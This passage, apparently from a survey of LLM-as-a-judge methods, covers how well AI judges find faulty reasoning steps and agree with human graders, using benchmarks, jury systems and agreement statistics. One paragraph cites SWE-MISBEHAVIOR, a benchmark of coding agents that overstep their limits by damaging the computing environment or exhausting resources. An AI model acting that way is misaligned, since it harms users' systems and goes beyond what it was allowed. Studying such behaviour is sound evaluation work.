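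The main tests of FACT-E measure final answers, so they don't show how well it finds faulty steps. Sun and colleagues sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the one with the highest score. With GPT-4o-mini on a set of competition problems, 86.6% of the answers chosen this way were correct, against 82.8% for a method that combined several sampled answers and 78.7% for a single solution. On grade-school problems, the same version of FACT-E got 91.8%, slightly less than either alternative. Some of the gains could come from the confidence score alone, which already estimates whether the answer is right. Every cut also requires at least one new continuation and one more comparison, which would take a lot of computation for a trace with 154 steps.

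### From step scores to one score

If nine steps of a solution score 1 and the tenth scores 0, the average is still 0.9, but the minimum is 0. The minimum is better for errors, since one false step can invalidate a proof. An average suits a quality that can vary from step to step, such as relevance to the question. ROSCOE averages alignment over the steps but bases its contradiction score on the worst contradiction.

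Pandit and colleagues use the strictest rule, under which a solution is correct only if every step is. Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 correct solutions out of 72, even though more than half of its steps were correct. The rule also magnifies a judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it would reject about 37% of flawless nine-step solutions.

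### Testing judges on hard proofs

Pandit and colleagues built the benchmark Hard2Verify to test whether a judge can find the faulty steps in proofs by strong models. They took 80 problems from ten recent mathematics competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. After they removed badly formatted solutions, 200 were left, averaging 9.3 steps each. Mathematical experts spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps, with the official solutions as a reference and three rounds of review. They marked 780 of the 1,860 steps as wrong.

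This number is high because a step counts as wrong if it lacks sufficient justification, even if its conclusion is true, or if it builds on an earlier mistake. A judge that finds the original mistake and traces its consequences can therefore get credit for several steps at once.

The main measure is *balanced F1*, which combines two rates. *Recall* is the share of faulty steps that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of correct steps that it leaves alone. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

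balanced F1 = 2 × recall × specificity / (recall + specificity)

Balanced F1 is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of the two rates. A judge that approved every step in Hard2Verify would be correct on 58% of them, but its recall and balanced F1 would both be 0. Flagging steps by coin toss would give a balanced F1 of 50.

Several judges did worse than chance. GPT-4.1 scored 24.7 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 18.4, because they approved almost everything. GPT-5 scored 85.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1. The ranking roughly followed the models' ability to solve hard problems, which suggests that a judge needs some of that ability to check a solution. In one typical miss, Seed-OSS-36B accepted a solution in which Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then used it for all inputs.

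The six process reward models scored between 12.9 and 60.3. One of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 37.3 at finding the first faulty step in Hard2Verify, compared with 78.3 on the same task in ProcessBench, the older benchmark with solutions by weaker models. A process reward model that works well on familiar competition problems can therefore work poorly on harder proofs.

### A jury of judges

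Even good judges miss errors, and they don't always miss the same ones. Reasoning Jury, a system that Wang and colleagues at Amazon described in August 2026, therefore gives the same trace to several judges, called jurors.

Each juror gets the problem, the numbered steps and the final response, and lists defects without seeing the other jurors' work. Each entry gives the step numbers, what went wrong, a severity (neutral, minor, major or fatal) and a quotation as evidence. The prompt tells the juror to leave out any criticism that could apply equally well to a different problem.

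The system can then combine the lists in two ways. In *consolidation*, another judge reads the trace and all the lists. It checks each defect against the text, merges duplicates and adds anything the jurors missed. In *deliberation*, the jurors debate. A moderator model chooses which juror goes next and which disagreement it should address. That juror rereads the trace and defends a claim, withdraws it or raises a new one. The debate ends when a full round adds no new argument, everyone agrees, the arguments start to repeat, or it reaches a fixed limit. The verdict includes a defect if a majority of the jurors endorsed it or none contested it.

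The moderator receives only the debate, without the problem or the trace. Wang and colleagues worried that a moderator with its own assessment of the proof could suppress a juror by never calling on it. The precaution is sensible, but they didn't test whether it makes any difference.

They ran the system on Hard2Verify with three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the jury. These are the scores with deliberation, next to those of single judges using the same defect-list prompt:

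| Judge | Balanced F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 | 82.8% |
| Jury of three gpt-oss-120b | 82.3 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 | 62.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 | 56.5% |
| Best single gpt-oss-120b | 69.3 | 55.3% |

Opus was usually right when it flagged a step, but it missed more than a third of the faulty ones. The jury found many more and beat Opus, Sonnet and Gemini, but not GPT-5.4. The 1.6-point difference between the jury and GPT-5.4 is within the uncertainty of GPT-5.4's score (±2.8 points), so the two seem to have performed about equally well. With consolidation instead of deliberation, the jury scored 80.3.

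The jury also cost less than Opus. Checking all 200 solutions cost $79.13 with Opus, $12.35 with the deliberating jury (16% as much) and $6.50 with the jury using consolidation (8%). The savings came entirely from gpt-oss-120b's low price per token. The deliberating jury used 7.6 times as many tokens as Opus and made 2,173 calls instead of 200. The calls in a debate have to run one after another, which makes the system slow. This hardly matters for cleaning a dataset overnight, but it would matter to a user waiting for an answer.

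### How much does the debate add?

Most of the improvement seems to come from several independent readings. When Wang and colleagues skipped the debate and flagged every step that any of the three jurors had listed, the score was 80.2, only 2.1 points lower than with the debate. Across six different juries, the debate did better than this pooling in four cases and worse in two. A majority vote did much worse, at 67.4, because the jurors rarely flagged the same steps. Pandit and colleagues had similarly found that, with gpt-oss-20b, a majority vote over as many as 16 quick readings was hardly better than a single reading, while letting the model reason for longer helped considerably.

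Using different models as jurors made little difference. A jury of five different open models scored 80.8, slightly below three copies of gpt-oss-120b. The quality of the jurors mattered more, since three copies of the weaker Qwen3.6-27B scored only 72.5. Adding four other models to GPT-5.4 raised its score from 83.9 to 84.4, which is too small a gain to justify the extra calls.

The prompt complicates all these comparisons. In the original prompt, Pandit and colleagues asked judges for a verdict on every step, whereas Wang and colleagues asked for a list of specific defects. GPT-5.4 did slightly better with the original prompt, scoring 85.3. The difference was larger for gpt-oss-120b, which scored 74.6 on its own with the original prompt, so the jury's advantage over a single copy given that prompt is closer to 8 points than 13. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.1 with the original prompt, which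 is higher than the jury's score, although it is an older model than the Gemini 3.1 Pro that the jury beat. Opus and Sonnet might also have done better with that prompt. There is good evidence that several readings beat one, but much of the jury's lead over the commercial models may be due to the prompt.

### Are the explanations any good?

These scores measure only whether a judge flagged the right steps. A juror that objected to step 2 of the ticket response because ticket A "costs €58" would get the same credit as one that gave the correct price, €48. Wang and colleagues did not check the descriptions or the severity ratings against human judgments.

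One experiment tested whether descriptions of the faulty steps were useful. Nemotron 3 Super attempted each of 30 competition problems 64 times, and 80.0% of its 1,920 answers were correct. A jury of four other open models found at least a minor defect in 877 of the reasoning traces, including 372 of the 384 with wrong answers. For each of those 877 traces, Nemotron then attempted the problem again from scratch, once with only the step numbers of the faulty steps and once with their descriptions and severity ratings as well.

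| | Step numbers only | With descriptions and severity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after the retry | 71.2% | 76.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 146 of 372 | 181 of 372 |
| Right answers spoiled | 27 of 505 | 18 of 505 |

The descriptions therefore helped, at least in combination with the severity ratings, by an average of 4.1 points per problem (95% interval 2.3 to 6.1). Some descriptions included the correct value, so part of the benefit may have come from revealing some of the solution.

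The effect of the step numbers is less clear. Before the retry, 57.6% of the flagged traces had correct answers, so accuracy rose by almost 14 points with step numbers alone. But a second attempt might have raised accuracy even without feedback, and Wang and colleagues did not test this. No person checked the 505 flagged traces with correct answers, so we also don't know how many contained a real error.

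### Long traces that correct themselves

DeltaBench, from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the raw output of a reasoning model than Hard2Verify, whose proofs are finished solutions. It contains 1,236 long traces in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning, averaging 4,418 tokens. Each trace is divided into sections, 16 on average, and annotators recorded whether each section tried a new strategy, whether it was useful and whether it contained an error.

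Judges do much worse here. On the 1,226 traces that Opus 4.6 could process, it had a balanced F1 of 58.4, while GPT-5.4 scored 61.8 and the jury of three gpt-oss-120b models scored 61.5. The judges rank in the same order as on Hard2Verify, but none scores far above the 50 expected from a coin toss.

Balanced F1 also doesn't show how many of the flags were wrong. On Hard2Verify, about 81% of the steps the jury flagged were faulty according to the experts. On DeltaBench the figure was 17%, and it was about the same for Opus and GPT-5.4. This is partly because far fewer of DeltaBench's sections are faulty. The instructions may also have been a poor match for the labels. Wang and colleagues told the judges to flag everything that followed from an error, while DeltaBench's own scoring method excludes flags after the last section the annotators marked. Someone who used these judges to find errors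 in raw traces would still have to dismiss many false alarms.

The labels are awkward for this kind of text. Wang and colleagues followed DeltaBench in counting a section as faulty if it contained an error or was not useful. A section in which a model tries a reasonable method, sees that it leads nowhere and moves on can therefore be labelled faulty even if it contains no mistake.

Self-correction causes a similar problem. In one of Nemotron's traces, the model was looking for sets of integers with a certain property and wrote that such a set could not contain consecutive numbers. In the next step, it gave the correct condition, that the set could not contain *three* consecutive numbers. The jury still listed the first statement as a minor defect, and the benchmark scoring counts minor and fatal defects equally. The flag is accurate, since the statement is false, but it is of little use to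 someone who wants to know whether the final answer depends on a mistake, because the model had already fixed this one.

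## How is a judge's agreement with people measured?

*Meta-evaluation* means testing an evaluator, usually by comparing its scores with human labels. The earlier results used several measures of agreement. For example, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.68 with people's, and GPT-4o-mini's were within one point of a person's 78% of the time. These two statistics measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which judge agreed better with people.

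### Agreement on sound and unsound reasoning

Suppose a person and a judge each read the same 100 responses and label the reasoning in each as sound or unsound.

| | Judge: sound | Judge: unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: sound | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Person: unsound | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of responses that the judge and the person label the same way, here 88%. A judge that called every response sound would agree with the person on 90%, even though it would never find a fault.

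*Cohen's kappa* allows for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The person and the judge each call 90% of the responses sound. If their labels were independent, both would say "sound" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of responses and "unsound" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. Their observed agreement is 88%, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance, which is what a judge that calls every response sound would get.

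Now suppose that half the responses are unsound and the two raters agree on 44 of each kind, with six disagreements each way as before. Agreement is still 88%, but chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.76. The rise partly reflects better detection, since this judge finds 44 of 50 unsound responses and the judge in the earlier example found 4 of 10. But kappa also depends on the share of responses that are unsound. A judge that labels 88% of each kind correctly has a kappa of 0.76 when half the responses are unsound and 0.53 when a tenth are, so kappas from datasets with different shares are not comparable.

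*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

For the table of 100 responses, alpha is 1 − 0.12 / 0.181 = 0.34, almost the same as kappa. Researchers use alpha because it works with any number of annotators, with missing labels, and with rating scales on which a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Like kappa, it depends on how common each label is, and it doesn't show which annotator disagreed with the others.

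### When one label is rare

Kappa can be near zero even when two raters agree on almost every item. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa with human annotators of 0.85 on file-reading violations, but −0.01 on damage to the computing environment and −0.02 on exhausting resources. The agents rarely committed the last two violations, so nearly every label was "no violation". The same can happen on a rating scale with weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a weighted kappa of −0.11 for one quality, even though 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and the rest were one point apart.

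This is usually called the kappa paradox, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes the low values to the imbalance. But low values can also mean that the judge is missing violations. If a person and a judge each flag one run out of 100, and not the same one, they agree on 98% of the runs, but kappa is −0.01 and the judge has missed the only violation the person found. A result on one violation is very weak evidence about the judge in either direction, so more examples of violations are needed.

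Some researchers change the statistic instead. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation data are deliberately skewed, and reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. With two labels, PABAK (prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa) is twice the percent agreement minus 1. AC1 uses a different estimate of chance agreement, which shrinks as one label comes to dominate. In the table of 100 responses, PABAK is 0.76 and AC1 is 0.85, but the judge that calls everything sound would score higher, at 0.80 and 0.89. The high values therefore don't show that the judge in the table misses most of the faults.

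In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) propose averaging the judge's success rates on sound and unsound responses. The judge in the table passes 84 of the 90 sound responses (93.3%) and catches 4 of the 10 unsound ones (40%), so its balanced accuracy is 66.7%. A judge that calls every response sound gets 50%, however many are sound. Balanced F1, the measure for Hard2Verify, uses the same two rates.

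Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 responses, of which 83 violate a policy. Judge A finds 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses. Judge B finds 57% and clears 92%. B has higher plain accuracy (90% against 85%), but A has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). They call A the better judge because they want to compare how often different models break the policy. Someone who has to read every flagged response might prefer B, since 41% of its flags are correct, compared with 32% of A's.

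### Agreement on a scale

Many judges give a score rather than a label. Suppose a person and a judge score four responses from 1 to 5:

| Response | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 3 |
| R | 3 | 5 |
| S | 4 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation replaces each score with its rank and compares the ranks. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a response's two ranks and *n* is the number of responses. Here only R and S have swapped places, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

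The Kendall correlation is the number of pairs of responses that both raters put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Five of the six pairs here are in the same order, which gives (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Two papers may report 0.67 and 0.8 for the same scores because they use different correlations.

The judge is too generous, but neither correlation shows this. Its score matched the person's only once, and if the pass mark were 3, it would pass Q as well as R and S. Both correlations also depend on which responses are chosen, because almost any judge can score an excellent response above a terrible one.

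*Mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences, here (1 + 1 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 1.5. It gives large errors extra weight but doesn't show their direction. A judge that always gives the same score can also have a low mean squared error if most responses deserve roughly that score. *Signed bias* is the average of the differences with their signs, here +1, so the judge scores a point too high on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a judge with no bias can still make many errors. In the table of 100 responses, the bias is zero because there are six errors each way, but the judge missed six of the ten unsound responses.

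### Other people as the yardstick

A judge's agreement with people should be compared with how often people agree with each other. In the physics pilot, annotators agreed on the first faulty step only 43% of the time, so a judge that matched one of them on half of the first errors would be doing well. Annotators agreed on the yes-or-no verdicts 86% of the time, so matching one of them on only half of those would be very poor. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AltRA-Test* that individual people also disagree with the majority label, so a judge's accuracy against that label means little until we know how well a person would do.

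A judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If two people each give the right yes-or-no label 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, they agree with each other on 82% of responses. A judge that is always right would agree with each of them on 90%.

Agreement with people is a poor measure of a judge when those people barely agree with one another. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), a study of language models' internal activations, the human annotators of 58 items had an average kappa of only 0.29 with one another. The judge's average kappa with them was 0.44, and it passed a formal test for replacing an annotator. The judge agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with one another, but the labels were still very noisy.

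People can also agree and be wrong. If three annotators skim a proof and miss the same gap, they agree perfectly, and a judge that finds the gap gets a lower agreement score. Where an independent check exists, as with arithmetic or the price of ticket A, it is better to compare the judge with the facts than with people.

Some studies can't compare a judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models as judges on 534 items, most of them about harmful or otherwise undesired output. One person wrote all the labels, so we can't tell whether a judge that differed from them was wrong or gave a label that a second person would also have given. They also balanced the two labels and scored the judges by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with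 the share of faults found. The first share would fall on ordinary traffic, where faults are rarer.

### May a judge replace an annotator?

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a pass-or-fail test that compares a judge with human annotators. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The researcher leaves out one annotator and checks, item by item, whether the judge or that annotator is closer to the remaining people. Closer means matching more of them for labels, and having a smaller root mean squared error for numerical scores. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, then uses a statistical test to determine which annotators the judge beats, with a small allowance in the judge's favor because it is cheaper. A judge that beats at least half of the annotators passes. On nine of ten datasets, at least one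 of six models from that period, such as GPT-4o, passed with some prompt.

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) replaces one annotator with the judge and tests whether the group's agreement stays the same. A judge that raised agreement too much would fail, which makes sense if the aim is to preserve the variety of human opinion, but not if it is to get accurate labels.

Both tests need the same people to label every item, and crowd workers often label only a few each. Omar and colleagues published a version in November 2026 that avoids this:

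1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each item.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's.
3. Compute Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed ones.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The judge passes if the mixed labels stay within a set margin of the human ones in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement. If the human alpha is 0.40, the disagreement is 0.60 and the mixed alpha may be up to 0.06 lower.

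The study covered 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning first, the judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95 (47%), but this figure is probably optimistic because it depends on choosing the prompt after seeing the results. Results depended heavily on the task, as every text judge passed on a set of restaurant reviews and none passed on a set about loneliness where the human alpha was 0.90.

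One of the image datasets has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether passing the test reflected accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good support for the test, though sorting pictures into ten categories is very different from checking an argument. None of the datasets involved finding faulty steps in a model's reasoning.

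The margin grows with human disagreement, so the test becomes too easy to pass when people hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is 0.2 or above. Even then, a pass supports replacing only one of three people with the judge. If a developer replaces all three, nobody is left to outvote the judge when it keeps making the same mistake.

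### Correcting the rate that a judge reports

Often the developer doesn't need a verdict on each response, only the share that are sound. Suppose the judge from the table of 100 responses reads a new model's output and calls 80% of it sound. It passes 93.3% of sound responses, and also 60% of unsound ones, since it catches only 40%. If the true share of sound responses is θ, the judge should report

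0.933 × θ + 0.60 × (1 − θ)

Setting this equal to 0.80 and solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

θ = (0.80 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.40 − 1) = 60%

The judge's figure was 20 points too high. On the original 100 responses it was exactly right, because the judge made six errors in each direction and they cancelled out. This judge's errors cancel out only when 90% of the responses are sound. Its figure is too high when the share of sound responses is lower than that, and too low when the share is higher.

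The judge also shrinks differences between models. True rates of 90% and 60% become reported rates of 90% and 80%, so a 30-point gap shrinks to 10 points. Collot and colleagues show that the shrinking factor is always the sum of the two success rates minus 1, here 0.933 + 0.40 − 1 = 0.33. This factor is called *Youden's J*. The correction divides by it, so when the judge is poor, the correction magnifies any error in the estimated rates.

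The catch rate of 40% was estimated from ten responses. If the true catch rate were 30%, the corrected rate would be 43%, and if it were 50%, the corrected rate would be 69%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and for the limited number of new responses. Even if the judge read an unlimited number of the new model's responses, the 95% interval in this example would be roughly 27% to 90%, which includes the uncorrected rate of 80%.

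More human labels would help, particularly on unsound responses. If the 100 labelled responses had been half sound and half unsound, with the same success rates, the interval would be about 42% to 84%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first, then using the error rates in that pilot to decide how many more of each to label.

This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new model. Lee and colleagues prove that the correction still works when the share of sound responses changes, provided the error rates stay fixed. Those rates might change, for instance if the new model writes more persuasive mistakes.

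In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compares two models on a set of biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

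Biology was the most extreme case, and the difference in J was a clear sign of the problem. In mathematics, the two values of J were statistically indistinguishable and the models were almost tied, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

The alternative is to have people label some of the new model's own responses. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the human result on that sample and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's rate on all the responses and its rate on the sample. If people call 62% of the sample sound, while the judge passes 82% of the sample and 80% of all the responses, the simplest estimate is 62 + (80 − 82) = 60%. Refined versions give the adjustment less weight when the judge is poor. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this approach had less bias in small samples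 and made better use of the labels than the correction formula. In Fiedler's biology example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

This requires a new set of human labels for every model, an expense that judges were supposed to avoid. Fiedler recommends that anyone who reports a judge-based rate at least state whether it is corrected, what the judge's two success rates are, and whether those success rates come from the model under test.

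### Rare faults at MagicSchool

*Precision* is the share of a judge's flags that are correct. In the table of 100 responses it was 4 out of 10, and it falls quickly as faults become rarer. If one response in a thousand is faulty, a judge that catches every fault and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about ten false alarms for each real fault.

Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026), in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf*, describe this problem at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The company runs 21 evaluators, each a judge with a rubric for one kind of fault, such as a factual error or a weak argument. Their flags go to human analysts. Over six months, the evaluators flagged 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined them and did not confirm 94% of them.

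The team then tested the 21 evaluators on 2,482 synthetic cases, producing about 52,000 verdicts. Of the 4,002 flags the evaluators raised, 24 were correct, a precision of 0.6%. The false flags were under 8% of the verdicts, a rate that would seem acceptable on a balanced test.

Rohlfs and colleagues made three changes. For most evaluators, the same judge now reads the response up to five times and flags it only if it fails every time. They chose the judge model separately for each evaluator, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They also softened the rubrics. Under the sycophancy rubric, three phrases of excessive praise used to be enough to fail a response, but now the praise has to dominate it. After these changes, the evaluators raised 88 flags, of which 43 were correct, a precision of 49%. The team did not test the changes separately, though its records suggest that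 the rubrics mattered most.

The two precision figures come from different audits. People checked all 88 later flags by hand, but fixed rules dismissed some of the 4,002 earlier ones, perhaps including real faults. Even if the earlier audit had missed 43 more real faults, precision would have been only 1.7%, so the improvement is real. It is uneven, though, because 30 of the 43 correct later flags came from two evaluators that detect truncated or malformed text. Of the 58 flags from the other 19 evaluators, 13 were correct, or 22%. The paper is inconsistent about one of those 19, which checks whether a response covers everything the user asked for. Its 20 flags are listed as false in the main text but true in an appendix. Only the main text fits the total of 43, since those 20 flags and the 30 above would already make 50. The team also tuned the evaluators on the same 2,482 cases, so precision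 on new cases could be lower.

Fewer flags could mean that the evaluators were missing serious failures, so the team tested them on a second set of 570 severe cases, with 12 to 79 for each evaluator. The team chose the kinds of failure and had language models write the users' messages. For most cases, they prompted a model to produce the bad response. For subjects such as self-harm, where commercial models refused, they wrote the responses themselves with help from an older open model. People reviewed every case, several judges also had to agree that it was a failure, and the team dropped anything borderline or disputed. The final evaluators caught all 570 failures.

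That result is partly circular, because the team had already removed the cases on which judges disagreed with people. It is also imprecise for the smallest groups, since a judge that catches all 12 cases in a group could have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%. The set contains no moderate failures, and nobody labelled the thousands of unflagged cases in the main benchmark, so the share of ordinary faults that the evaluators now miss is unknown.

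The changes make such misses more likely. If a judge has a 70% chance of flagging a borderline fault on each reading, and the readings are independent, it will flag the fault on all five readings only 17% of the time. Under six of the softened rubrics, including the one for weak arguments, a single local fault is no longer enough to fail a response. A judge using a rubric like that would probably pass the ticket response despite its false price.

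## How closely do judges agree with people about reasoning?

The best-known early evidence that judges agree with people comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4 and a group of people, mostly graduate students, read two models' answers to the same question and picked the better one. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

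Those figures measure agreement on overall preference. People and judges could all miss the false price and still prefer the ticket response to one that chose ticket C. Only some of the questions involved mathematics or reasoning, and GPT-4 was much weaker on those. In a small test, it accepted a wrong answer to a mathematics question in 14 of 20 attempts. This fell to 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written beforehand.

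To find out whether judges agree with people about reasoning, researchers need people to grade the reasoning itself. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 did this, and their results range from close agreement to almost none.

### Grading students' mathematics

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 224 answers that high-school students wrote to 14 exam problems, on subjects such as trigonometry and sequences, and 224 answers that language models wrote to the same problems. Experts graded both sets with a marking scheme that awards points for each stage of the solution. Four judges then graded the same answers, with the marking scheme and a reference solution in the prompt.

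| Judge | Same score as experts: students | Same score: models | Off by 2+ points: students | Off by 2+ points: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

People were far more consistent. A second person regraded 50 of the student answers, gave the same score on 82.0% of them, and never differed from the original score by two points or more. A vague marking scheme therefore can't explain all of the judges' errors. All four judges are older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

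Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points on 64 student answers, and Mao and colleagues looked for the cause of each:

- In 26 cases, the dispute was over how much an error should cost. Gemini often gave credit for later work that followed correctly from a mistake, while the experts did not.
- In 20 cases, the argument had a logical gap, such as a missing case, that the experts penalized more heavily.
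- In 18 cases, the student had skipped steps or written them in a non-standard way.

None of the 64 involved a valid alternative method that the expert or the judge had missed. This may be partly because the team also corrected expert grades it found to be wrong during the review.

In one case, a student replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x*, which equals sin 2*x*, with 2 sin 2*x* and used the wrong function for the rest of the problem. The expert gave 2 points out of 14. Gemini identified the mistake as a major error in its explanation but gave 11. In another case, a student stated the side lengths of a triangle without showing the algebra that leads to them. The expert gave 9 out of 14, but Gemini gave full marks because the wording implied that the student had done the algebra.

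### Unfamiliar reasoning or different marking habits?

Mao and colleagues suggest that judges have trouble with students' reasoning because it is unlike the text that language models produce. They turned each faulty passage into a vector and found that the models' errors formed tight clusters, while the students' errors were more spread out. They also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a small model, Qwen3-8B, could predict the next step in a faulty passage. Steps written by language models averaged 0.33, and steps written by students averaged 0.11. Two other small models gave similar results.

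This shows that the two sets of errors differ, but not that the difference causes the bad grades. The study doesn't test whether judges did worse on the less predictable student answers, which would be more direct evidence. The measure also seems sensitive to formatting. When a model rewrote the students' steps in a textbook style, their average fell to 0.06, although the rewriting was supposed to make them look more like a model's work.

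A simpler explanation also fits the 64 cases: the judges and the experts had different marking habits. In both of the 14-point examples, Gemini identified what was wrong or missing but differed from the experts on how many points to deduct. The prompt may have encouraged this, since it told the judges to reward correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved". *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) points out that grading proofs involves course-specific conventions that teachers often leave unwritten. A second expert is likely to share those conventions, but a judge has to infer them. The conventions would also matter less for the models' answers if models tend to write out every step.

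There is some evidence against this explanation too. When Mao and colleagues included two graded student answers to the same problem in the prompt, one good and one poor, Gemini still matched the experts on only 38.3% of answers. Two examples may be too few to convey a teacher's habits, but if habits were the whole problem, the examples should have helped at least a little.

The comparison between students and models has other weaknesses. The students wrote by hand, and software transcribed and translated their work before the judges read it. The team removed answers with serious transcription errors, but smaller errors could remain, and the models' answers had none. The models were also small open ones, such as Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-8B, whose mistakes may be unusually easy to spot, so the gap could be smaller for a strong current model. Marking habits seem to me the most likely main cause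 of the large errors, but the study can't rule out other causes.

### When judges grade proofs well

Competition proofs are a more favourable case because experts can generally settle whether a proof works. They grade proofs from 0 to 7, usually against a published solution. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human graders labelled proofs as correct or incorrect and flagged fewer than 3% as uncertain, although they could decline to grade a proof.

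Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found the highest agreement, in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines for each problem and had it grade proofs by 14 models. Its average grade for each model correlated with the experts' average at 0.96 on a basic set of 30 problems and 0.93 on an advanced set. But when judges graded single proofs without a reference or guidelines, the best judge, o3, chose the right one of four categories only 54% of the time.

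Luong and colleagues attribute the difference to two factors. Averaging over 30 problems smooths out errors on individual proofs, and the judge in the first test had much more information. The models also varied widely in ability, with expert scores on the basic set ranging from 12% to over 80%, so ranking them roughly correctly was not very hard. The correlation of 0.96 is good evidence that the judge can rank models, but the 54% is more relevant to grading a single proof.

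Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, measured how much the extra information helps with single proofs. They had experts grade 435 proofs by three models, then gave o3 different materials:

| Material given to o3 | Within one point of the expert | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem and proof only | 49.5% | +0.92 |
| Reference solution added | 65.3% | +0.48 |
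| Marking scheme added | 72.8% | −0.38 |
| Both added | 76.5% | −0.01 |

Two experts' scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time. Without any extra documents, o3 gave overly high scores mainly to bad proofs, presumably because it couldn't assess how far they were from a complete solution. The choice of judge mattered even more than the documents. With both documents, GPT-4o came within one point of the human score on only 39.7% of proofs.

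Part of the agreement comes from the judge using the same marking scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problem, its grades moved further from the experts'. This supports the idea that disagreements are often about how many marks to deduct for an error. A shared scheme is not enough to ensure close agreement, though, because the judges of the student answers also had one.

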